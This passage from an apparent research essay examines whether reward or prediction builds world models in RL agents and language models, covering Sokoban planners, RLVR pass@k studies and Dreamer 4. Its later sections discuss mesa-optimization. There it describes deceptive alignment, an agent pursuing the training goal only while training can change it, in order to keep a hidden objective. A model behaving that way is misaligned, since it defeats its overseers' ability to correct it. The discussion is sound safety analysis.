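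Two of the results show how easily agents can fail to form maps. When Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in a single building with fixed coordinates, the agents learned nearly perfect routes there but never succeeded anywhere else. An agent in the textbook maze also trains in a single layout that never changes. An agent with a depth camera may not need to remember the walls, because it can see them. When Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode maps from such an agent, the untrained network did slightly better than the trained one on the overlap measure (42.9% to 40.1%), but worse on a second measure.

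### How much the architecture supplied

The DRC network suits Sokoban unusually well. Its memory already has the shape of the board, and its weights connect neighbouring squares, which are the only ones a push can affect. Training didn't have to discover that the world is a grid. Guez and colleagues compared it with other networks, and measured the share of new levels each could solve:

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
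|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| ResNet (a deeper convolutional network) | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM without a grid | 5% | 74% |

The architecture mattered a great deal early in training and less later. Even the LSTM without a grid eventually solved most levels, but none of these studies probed it, so we don't know whether it learned to plan.

Bush and colleagues also probed a ResNet, which has no recurrent memory. They found similar plans, which became more accurate from layer to layer up to a point, and interventions in the first layer worked very well. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also decoded plans from a ResNet, with an F1 score of 84.5%. Plans can therefore appear without recurrence, although both ResNets still preserve the layout of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms, including the path channels, in four more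 DRC networks that started from different random weights, so the path channels are not specific to one training run.

The evidence from other games is weaker. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, where the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the long-range plans they had seen in Sokoban. Probes could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but less accurately. Moving ghosts make long plans less useful, so the result may reflect the game more than the limits of training on reward. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary and consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

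The blind agents had less help from their architecture, because an LSTM has no built-in structure resembling a floor plan. But they received their exact position at every step, so they only had to work out what was around them.

### How dense the rewards were

Whether any of this bears on sparse reward depends on how these agents were trained:

| Agent | Reward | Training steps | Predictive loss |
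|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Bush and colleagues | −0.01 per step, +1 for a box on a target, −1 for removing one, +10 for finishing | 250 million | None listed |
| Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues | The same, but −0.1 per step | 2 billion | None listed |
| Blind navigation, Wijmans and colleagues | Progress towards the goal at every step, +2.5 for reaching it | About 2 billion | None |

The Sokoban agents' training also included small penalties that kept their weights or outputs small and their policies varied, but these penalties contain no information about how boxes move. The agents may have learned partly from bootstrapped value targets, but those are part of the reward gradient too.

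The blind agents' reward was about as dense as a reward can be. For every action except stopping, it was

$$r_t = -\Delta d - 0.001$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change in the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal. A step of 0.25 metres in the right direction earns up to 0.249, and a step that a wall blocks completely earns −0.001. A step into a dead end can cost the agent points even if it brings the goal closer in a straight line. The simulator needs the true floor plan to calculate this, so the reward contains information about the walls. The agents never receive the reward as an input, and they get none in new buildings, but during training it corrected them at every step. This experiment refutes the idea that reward can never build a world model, but it has almost no bearing on sparse reward.

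Sokoban is closer to a sparse-reward task. The step penalty is the same whatever the agent does, so only the points for boxes and the final bonus distinguish good moves from bad ones. But half of the training levels can be solved in 30 steps or fewer, so an agent that solves a typical level gets a point about every seven or eight moves. An untrained agent can earn its first point by bumping a box onto a nearby target, and the points for single boxes lead it towards the bonus for all four, much as the early items in Minecraft led Dreamer towards diamonds. Episodes also last at most 120 steps, so the agent gets at least two million of them in 250 million steps.

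In those episodes, the Sokoban agent only had to learn the game's rules and a way of using them. The rules are short and never change, and the agent sees the whole board, so its weights don't have to store the layout of each level. The blind agents' weights likewise hold a method for making maps, and each map comes from their observations. In the textbook maze, the agent's weights have to store the map itself.

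The Sokoban results are therefore good evidence against the claim that reward does not select for world models, since these agents learned part of a transition function and use it to earn more reward. They are only slight evidence against the weak-gradients claim, because the agent earns points for single boxes long before it can finish a level. A stricter test would remove those points, keep the +10 for finishing, and look for path channels. Neither team reports running this test. An untrained agent would rarely push all four boxes into place by chance, so it might never get a reward to learn from.

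## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

The Sokoban agents had to learn everything from reward. Language models, by contrast, receive rewards only after pretraining, often on trillions of tokens. Developers then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct solution to a maths or coding problem and 0 for an incorrect one.

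Pretrained models can show what reward adds after predictive training, but not what a network would learn from reward alone, because they have already learned so much when the rewards start. Any world model in a language model is implicit, whereas Dreamer 4, which learns from recorded video before it trains on reward, has an explicit one.

### Rank-1 adapters

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which turns an input vector $x$ into an output $Wx$. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of $W$. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

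$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed number, and the rank is the number of columns in $B$, which is also the number of rows in $A$. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a^\top$, so

$$W'x = Wx + \gamma\,(a \cdot x)\,b$$

The update takes the dot product of the input with $a$ and adds that multiple of the fixed vector $b$ to the output. With $\gamma = 1$, $a = (1, -1)$ and $b = (0.5, 0)$, the update raises the first output by 1 for the input $(3, 1)$ and changes nothing for $(2, 2)$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

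Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. At the best learning rate found for each, rank-1 adapters and full fine-tuning reached the same peak accuracy, within the noise. The company chose a Llama model because the Qwen models' pretraining had included data that improves maths, which makes it harder to measure what reinforcement learning contributes. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves, and both kinds of training led the model to backtrack and check its own work.

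In supervised training, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept up on small datasets but fell behind when the dataset exceeded their capacity. The information argument for small adapters predicts this difference, because a reward carries few bits.

The result is weak evidence about where the model's knowledge came from. The frozen weights hold nearly all of it, and they came from pretraining, but the experiment didn't compare pretraining with any other way of producing them. The adapter could also hold new knowledge, despite its small size. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million weights, and Thinking Machines cites earlier work estimating that neural networks can store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate the adapter could store about 6 million bits, enough for more than 5,000 full maps of the textbook maze. A small update could also change behaviour a lot, because a few numbers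 may be enough to direct existing knowledge at a new objective, which matters for the worry about mesa-optimizers.

Low rank may also help for reasons unrelated to information. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 3 billion weights using GRPO, which rewards each attempt relative to the average of several attempts at the same problem. The models drifted further from their starting policy as the rank went up. *Structure Over Scale* reports that, at moderate batch sizes, raising the rank past a threshold could make GRPO training collapse permanently. A rank-1 adapter may therefore match full fine-tuning partly because it limits drift and helps prevent collapse.

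Thinking Machines adds that its estimate of one bit per episode may not hold for methods that also learn to predict observations.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. The training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

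They then repeated two training runs with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. Both repeats produced almost the same network as the original run, and one was slightly more accurate on a maths test (72.2% against 69.8%).

These updates are small in a different way from the rank-1 update. They changed few weights, but those weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Changing every diagonal entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix alters only one entry in 4,096, yet the change has full rank, while a rank-1 change usually alters every entry. Reinforcement learning can apparently reach similar scores with either kind of update, so neither shows how much it taught the model.

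Reward doesn't seem to be the main cause of the unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 91.2% of the weights stayed the same after supervised training on correct answers the model had written itself, but only about 7% did after training with a preference-based method on unfamiliar text. The share of unchanged weights depends mostly on whether the training text resembles what the model would already write.

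Rounding explains much of the rest. These models store weights in bfloat16, which has about two to three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a weight $w$ has to move by roughly $|w|/256$ before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, or around 80 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of one millionth, a common choice for this kind of training.

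Training software usually also keeps a more precise copy of the weights. In a GRPO run on a model with 30 billion weights, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of the weights in this copy stayed the same after an update. Rounding hid most of the changes in the less precise copy. The contrast with supervised training remains under a more careful count. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which allows for the spacing of bfloat16 numbers, found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed unchanged in reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% in supervised training. So reinforcement learning makes smaller changes than supervised training, but it still moves most of the weights.

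Counting weights is an indirect way to tell whether knowledge has changed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internal representations of their own arithmetic errors. It concludes that reinforcement learning improved behaviour by changing the distribution of outputs, not by reshaping those representations. This is better evidence that reward did not change pretrained knowledge, though it covers only one narrow type.

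### What a model can do in 256 attempts

The main dispute is about whether RLVR lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If $p$ is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 goes from 16% to 45%, which looks like a big improvement. But the trained model can never score above 50%, and the base model overtakes it at seven attempts. At 128 attempts, the base model scores 96%.

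Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but the base models overtook them at large $k$. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

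With enough attempts, a model may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in a grade-school maths set. The base model got 25 of these right, and 24 of the 25 had at least one valid solution. For the trained model, it was 23 out of 25. Guessing therefore can't explain much of the result on that set. Their other check covered only two competition problems, where the trained model's solutions were ones to which the base model already assigned high probability.

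They also tested distillation, in which a model learns to predict the text of a stronger model's solutions. The distilled model beat its base model at every $k$. Training on another model's text therefore extended what the model could solve, while training on reward mostly made it more reliable. This fits the predictive-construction claim, although the stronger model had itself been trained on reward.

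### Replies and counter-replies

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, argued that the method can reach solutions the base model doesn't find even in many attempts, if training goes on long enough. But longer training isn't sufficient. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 maths problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

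Chen and colleagues nevertheless think that Yue and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion from such declines. In training, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the estimate of $p$ is at least 1/8, and pass@256 for that problem is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower scores on other problems. The average could therefore fall even if training produced real gains.

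To look for these gains, they followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but more problems dropped out than came in. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. They then built a method called BBG, which concentrates training on problems that the model rarely or never solves:

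| Test | Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Base | 64.5% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500 | GRPO | 77.5% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500 | BBG | 75.6% | 91.6% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.8% | 26.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025 | BBG | 9.9% | 32.0% | 63.3% |

The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 is only three problems out of 30. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts will fail all 256 about 60% of the time. When all eight attempts fail, the update can only shift probability from those wrong answers to other answers, and pretraining largely determines what those are. Reward may therefore be uncovering solutions that the pretrained model already produced on rare occasions, more than creating new ones.

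Reinforcement learning can also lose rare solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that if a model's few attempts miss a rare correct approach, training can lead the model to settle on a wrong one before the correct one ever earns a reward.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models (100 million weights each) on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew what the models had already seen. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems in that range. But reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. Training on problems that were far too hard brought no such gain,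 as one would expect when the reward is almost always zero.

They also varied how often the pretraining data included a second story setting, using only its simplest problems. When that setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning didn't transfer to it. At 1%, it transferred well, even to problems with 20 operations. Reward could evidently teach these models to build longer solutions, as long as prediction had taught them the component steps.

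It is less clear whether the model also needs examples of how to join the pieces. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. A model trained on supervised examples of two-part chains then learned from reward to solve chains of three to five parts. A model that had the individual skills but no examples of chains didn't improve at all. According to the paper, other researchers have found the opposite.

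*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that reward-trained models could use expression structures they hadn't seen in training when playing Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to hit a target. Pass@k doesn't show this because it counts correct answers regardless of how the model reached them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

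### A theorem about the trade-off

In October 2026, Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, set out to settle the matter with a proof. In this model, a policy picks strategy $j$ with probability $w_j$, and $f_j$ is that strategy's average success rate over all problems. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities to

$$w_j \propto w_{0,j}\, e^{\tau f_j}$$

where $w_{0,j}$ is the base model's probability and $\tau$ is training time. Suppose one strategy always solves problems A and B but never C, and another solves only C. A base model that uses each half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@2 of 75%. If training moves it to a 90–10 split, pass@1 rises to 63%, but success on C falls from 50% to 10% and pass@2 drops to 72%.

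Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve at least one problem, any gain in pass@1 makes the model worse on at least one problem. If the hardest problems can also be solved only by strategies with below-average success, the base model must have a higher pass@$k$ than the trained model at large $k$.

The mathematical model explains the crossover well, but it doesn't settle whether reward can produce new reasoning. Its list of strategies is fixed from the start, so it can't represent the invention of a new one. Liu also shows that if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve pass@1 without making any problem harder to solve.

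By late 2026, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do sometimes, and often makes its answers less varied. Reward can enable a model to solve new problems when they are slightly too hard for it and pretraining has supplied the component skills. Outside knowledge can also help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by giving models a teacher's guidance on the hardest problems and then using reinforcement learning to consolidate what they had learned.

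Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and fairly short training, so they don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to much larger models trained for longer. Pretraining clearly still matters at the largest scale. In November 2026, an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

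### Is there a coherent model to build on?

A pretrained model can predict well without having a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map that best fitted their outputs contained impossible streets. Networks trained on efficient routes also did much worse when the researchers forced detours, while networks trained on random routes handled them better. Efficient drivers rarely have to recover from a wrong turn, so their directions contain little information about most alternative routes.

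In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets. It did so accurately, but after fine-tuning to predict the forces acting on the planets, it did not recover Newton's law of gravitation. It had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits.

These transformers were trained on narrow data, so the results don't transfer directly to large language models. They still weaken the strongest form of the predictive-construction claim, because a network can learn useful features and reach a low predictive loss without learning a transition function that works away from familiar paths.

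### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 tests the same order of training, prediction before reward, on an agent that has to act. Hafner and colleagues used 2,541 hours of Minecraft play recorded from hired players, including video, mouse and keyboard actions, and an event log. The agent never practised in the real game.

Training had three stages. First, an encoder learned to compress frames by reconstructing them from versions with parts missing, and a transformer learned to predict the next compressed frame from the history and the player's actions. Next, the researchers added a policy head that imitated the players' actions and a reward head that predicted a sparse reward for each of 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. In the last stage, they froze the transformer and trained only the policy and value heads, using reinforcement learning on play simulated by the transformer.

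The agent then played 1,000 one-hour episodes in new Minecraft worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. DreamerV3's diamond rate of 0.4% is not directly comparable, because that agent practised in the game itself, with blocks that broke faster and episodes half as long.

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the policy. It helped most with the hardest items, which the agent also reached sooner than with imitation alone. These gains didn't require changing the world model, and training the whole transformer in the last stage helped only slightly more. For imitation, features from the world model also worked better than those of Gemma 3, a general image-and-text model trained on far more data.

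People playing the game inside the model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. This is a harder test than predicting recorded play because people can do things that the original players didn't. However, the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

The agent that found diamonds was trained with action labels for all its video. In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the video but included action labels for only 100 hours of it. The model got 85% of the benefit of full labels on one measure of how accurately it predicted the results of actions, and 100% on another. A model with action labels only from Minecraft's ordinary world also learned to predict the effects of actions in two other dimensions of the game, for which it had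 only unlabelled video. Most of what the model learned about Minecraft must have come from the video rather than the action labels.

Dreamer 4 is strong evidence that prediction can build an explicit world model, and that reward can then improve a policy without rebuilding that model. The separation isn't perfect, because the second stage also trained the transformer to predict rewards. The policy also began by imitating people who could already play, and a fixed list of subtasks guided it towards diamonds during the test. The players' goals shaped the world model's data too, because the recorded players chose where to dig and what to craft.

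## What separate origins would mean for learned optimization

Hafner and colleagues decided in advance what Dreamer 4 would learn from prediction and what it would learn from reward. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might unintentionally produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that searches for ways to meet an objective of its own. A predictive loss can supply the world model for such a search, but how much more likely this makes a mesa-optimizer depends on when search improves performance and on what else training has to supply.

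### When training favours a network that searches

Hubinger and colleagues argue that good performance requires narrowing a huge set of possible behaviours down to a few good ones. They measure this narrowing in bits, each of which halves the set. The base optimizer can do the narrowing during training by tuning the network's responses, or the trained network can do it while running by comparing possible actions.

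Suppose an environment comes in $N$ versions that each need a completely different policy. Let $P$ be the narrowing that the base optimizer can do in total, $x$ the narrowing that the network does for itself in each version, and $f(x)$ what it costs the base optimizer to produce a network that can do this. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model predicts that training will favour

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P$$

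The base optimizer has to divide its tuning among all $N$ versions of the environment, while the network can apply its whole search to whichever version it is in. If each bit of search uses up 50 bits of tuning, then with 10 versions, each version gains 1 bit of search and loses 5 bits of tuning, so training should produce no search. With 1,000 versions, each loses only 0.05 bits, so more diverse environments favour search.

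A sparse reward makes $P$ small. Hubinger and colleagues take $P$ to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps, but steps without reward do little to narrow down the learned algorithm. If $P = 1{,}000$ and each bit of search uses 50 bits of $P$, the base optimizer can build in at most 20 bits of search. If a predictive loss has already supplied most of what a search needs, and each bit of search uses only 5 bits of $P$, the maximum rises to 200 bits, and search becomes worthwhile at 5 versions instead of 50.

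Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. For a long maze, a list of every turn takes far more space to store than a short program that finds a path through any maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained on one long maze might therefore learn to solve any maze. This argument doesn't apply to the textbook maze, because its best route takes at most 28 bits to store, probably fewer than any path-finding program.

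Whether a network learns to search also depends on its design, training and environment. A larger network can represent more algorithms, and a memory lets it store intermediate results, so both make search more likely. A penalty on running time makes search less likely, because ready-made responses are faster. Gradient descent can also prevent a network from learning to search, because it improves the network in small steps and half a search algorithm may bring no benefit. Having people in the environment could make search more likely, since a network may need something like planning to predict people who plan. It could then use the same machinery to choose its own actions.

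Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered these conditions as theory, without experiments. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer. The Sokoban agents fit several of the conditions and did learn to plan, but it is still unclear to what extent they use an internal objective to compare plans.

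### Adopting the training objective or only knowing it

The base optimizer selects networks by their behavior, so it can't directly choose their objectives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. If the reward is for lamplight, an agent that maximises button presses behaves identically to one that maximises lamplight, and both earn full reward. Objectives like pressing the button may have an advantage, because an agent can pursue them without working out how they lead to the reward.

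With enough varied training, the network will probably come to contain a description of the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this description could end up either in the mesa-objective, which is the objective the network itself optimizes for, or in its world model. If the network internalizes the training objective, weight updates change the mesa-objective until it matches. The network could instead only model the training objective and keep optimizing for something else.

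Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent in a 3-by-3 grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The agent runs for five episodes, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two, its objective survives, and it can reach B in the last three. An agent that can predict these outcomes will therefore go to A during training. They call this deceptive alignment.

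Deceptive alignment requires a mesa-objective that extends beyond the next weight update. The agent must also represent that training is selecting it for some objective, represent roughly what that objective is, and predict that the selection will end.

In a better outcome, which Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment, the network models the training objective and its mesa-objective points to that model. The mesa-objective could then be something like "whatever the training is meant to reward", with the details filled in from the agent's knowledge. A pointer can take much less information than a full copy of the objective, but it requires the network to already have a model to point to.

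### Agents built from separate parts

The cleanest way to separate the origins of an agent's knowledge and its objective is to build them as different components. Byrnes describes such a design in *My AGI Threat Model*. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, to have a world model trained only on prediction, a value function trained on reward, and a planner that uses both. He sees this as an extension of systems like MuZero, although MuZero's model learns from reward-based targets.

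In Byrnes's design, the value function takes the world model's latent variables as its input, so the agent can want only things that its world model already represents. He compares this to how a person can like football only if they have the concept of football. Reward then determines which concepts get a high value. It may assign these values badly, because the same history of rewards can fit both a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying.

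In a comment on *My AGI Threat Model*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected to a claim that the value function is bound to be misaligned because it differs from the reward function. The two should differ, because a value function predicts future rewards. Byrnes agreed and said he should have compared the value function with the expected sum of rewards. This also limits the separation, because if that expectation comes from the learned world model, a mistake in the model produces wrong values even when the agent has learned the rewards perfectly.

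No part of this design has to be a mesa-optimizer, because the programmers supply the search. But the agent can still pursue goals its designers didn't intend, and Byrnes thinks it would by default. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in a search and training a model directly to predict reward could remove some causes of a wrong objective. They add that the reward model can still be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

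Byrnes defends the separation in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, arguing that a world model trained on prediction can remain just a world model. When a network learns to predict the next word of an existing text, the answer is already fixed, so the network gains nothing by influencing the world. Backpropagation adds some protection because it follows only the intended calculation from weights to prediction. If a predictor's computations happened to corrupt the memory that stores the right answers, making its predictions look better, trial-and-error learning would reinforce the corruption, but backpropagation would not. A policy gradient, by contrast, reinforces whatever actions preceded a reward, including actions that had their effect through the outside world.

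A predictor can still influence the world if people act on its forecasts. In one of Byrnes's examples, investors secretly read a model's predictions of share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Forecasts of a rise then come true more often than forecasts of a fall, and over time the model stops predicting falls. One of Byrnes's remedies is to give the model information about what people did with its forecasts.

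He thinks training a predictor is likely to produce optimizers inside it, because searching through several ways of interpreting the data can improve a prediction. He considers these optimizers harmless as long as they choose computations for their effect on the prediction and not for their effect on the outside world. If such an optimizer used a poor criterion, it would make poor predictions until training corrected it.

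In the comments, one of the researchers behind the mesa-optimization paper disagreed, arguing that training might produce a deceptive optimizer because it is the simplest network that predicts well, even if the loss doesn't reward real-world effects. Byrnes replied that a predictor that can't plan in the real world should be simpler still and predict just as well. That argument would not apply to a robot, which needs to plan. The researcher answered that real-world planning may come with abilities a good predictor needs anyway, such as building models and searching over strategies. Neither had experiments to settle this, and Byrnes called his claim about what training produces a low-confidence hunch.

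Yann LeCun proposed a similar but more elaborate design while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory keeps track of it. The world model, which learns mainly by observation, predicts what will happen next. The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost module calculates that cost using a hard-wired part for things like damage to the agent and a critic trained to predict later costs. The configurator adjusts the other modules for each task.

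Training never changes the hard-wired cost, so it can't drift. But all the modules are differentiable, and LeCun said that gradients of the cost can flow back through the other modules "for planning, reasoning, or learning". If designers use these gradients for learning, the cost also trains the world model, and the origins are no longer separate.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that explicit planning with a purely predictive model would make an agent easier to understand, because people could inspect a plan before the agent acted on it. It also warns that if all the modules train together, the world model or the configurator could learn a policy of its own. One commenter thought a system that already had an optimizer was unlikely to develop another, which fits Hubinger and colleagues' point about programmed search. The reply was that each module has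 its own job and might do it better by optimizing something. For example, the built-in planner searches over actions, but it doesn't help the perception module work out what a blurred object is.

Some recent systems keep the world model, the planner and the goal fully separate. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses no reward and relies on a programmed planner to search for actions. The planner in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) keeps its world model frozen and learns neither a policy nor a value function. A person supplies the goal in both systems, so these agents have no learned objective.

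However, researchers can have a reason to mix the parts if doing so improves performance. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues found that purely predictive latent states were of limited use for planning. They trained the latent space so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other, which significantly improved planning on simple control tasks. The world model then contains a value function. *LeWAM* (2026) goes further and trains a single predictor both to forecast consequences and to choose actions, so both objectives shape the same features. It learns actions from recorded behaviour and uses no reward, but it no longer separates the world model from the policy.

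### The cost of search in a pretrained network

A language model lacks such boundaries from the start, because one network learns to predict text and reward then changes the same weights. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume that developers will build AGI in roughly this way, with rewards based on human feedback.

We can think of what training has to supply for a mesa-optimizer as a sum:

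$$C = C_{\text{model}} + C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{objective}}$$

A sparse reward may never provide enough signal to train a world model, a search procedure and an objective. If predictive losses have already trained the world model, reward needs to train only the other two, and the objective might take little additional signal. For example, an agent that already has the concept of a diamond can aim for diamonds once something in the network marks that concept as the target.

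One reply is that ready-made features also make simple heuristics easier to learn. In the four-square corridor, self-prediction produces a feature that falls steadily from left to right. If the reward is at the right-hand end, a value head needs only one negative weight on this feature to make its estimates rise towards the goal. The agent can then learn to move right without searching.

The textbook maze gives a rough way to compare these effects. A table of the best move from each square takes up to 94 bits for each goal, and a full map takes 1,040. Naming a goal square takes about 6. Suppose a search procedure takes 300 bits, and good features cut the cost of a heuristic to 40 bits per goal. Those last two numbers are invented. The table shows how many bits reward would have to supply:

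| What the agent learns from reward | 1 goal | 10 goals | 20 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of moves, no features from prediction | 94 | 940 | 1,880 |
| Search, no map from prediction | 1,346 | 1,400 | 1,460 |
| Heuristics on ready-made features | 40 | 400 | 800 |
| Search with a ready-made map | 306 | 360 | 420 |

For an agent with a single fixed goal in a single fixed maze, heuristics are easier to learn than search, whether or not prediction has already supplied a world model. With 20 goals, search is easier to learn in both cases. Prediction changes the outcome only at intermediate numbers of goals, such as 10, where it makes search easier to learn than heuristics.

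But this result depends on the invented numbers. Without prediction, search takes fewer bits than heuristics once there are 16 goals. With prediction, that threshold falls to 9, but if good features also reduce a heuristic from 40 bits per goal to 20, it rises to 22. Prediction would then make search less likely than it was without prediction. The argument is therefore inconclusive unless we know whether prediction saves more bits for search or for heuristics, and the answer probably differs between tasks.

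Predictive training may also not provide everything the network needs to search with its world model. The network has to run the model on imagined situations as well as real ones. In agents like SPR, the transition model sits on a separate branch that the policy can't use. In a network without recurrence, each layer runs once per output, so looking five moves ahead might take about five copies of the transition function in successive layers. A recurrent network could reuse one copy, and a language model could write down a predicted outcome and read it back. Even then, the world model may be unreliable, as it was in the transformers that predicted legal taxi routes but had learned an impossible map of New York.

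Gradient descent reaches a solution through small changes that each improve performance, not by finding the one with the fewest bits. This may be the stronger reason to expect prediction to help. The beginnings of a search procedure are useless without a world model, but once an agent has one, even a crude comparison of two predicted outcomes could earn extra reward, and training could then strengthen that comparison.

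Some indirect evidence suggests that reward can bring out search in a pretrained network with only small changes to its weights. Language models trained on reward learned to backtrack and check their work even when training could change only a low-rank adapter. Backtracking resembles search, with the model's own text acting as a memory. But pretraining may already have taught the model to backtrack sometimes, and the behaviour doesn't show what objective, if any, the model uses to compare its options. The small weight changes are also compatible with the model having learned a new set of heuristics.

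A better test would train two groups of Sokoban agents on the same rewards, add a predictive loss to one group, and check which group develops plans first. The existing agents had no predictive loss, so they show that reward alone can produce both a world model and search when it comes often enough, but not how much reward search would need if a predictive loss helped train the world model.

### Optimization learned from prediction alone

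The argument so far has assumed that the search procedure must be learned from reward. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues found evidence that next-item prediction alone can produce one kind of optimization. They trained transformers on artificial sequences of numbers. In the simplest sequences, a fixed rule turned each item into the next. Every sequence had its own rule, which the network had to infer from the items so far.

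Let $s_t$ be an item and $\Phi$ a guess at the rule. The guess has an error of

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac12 \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

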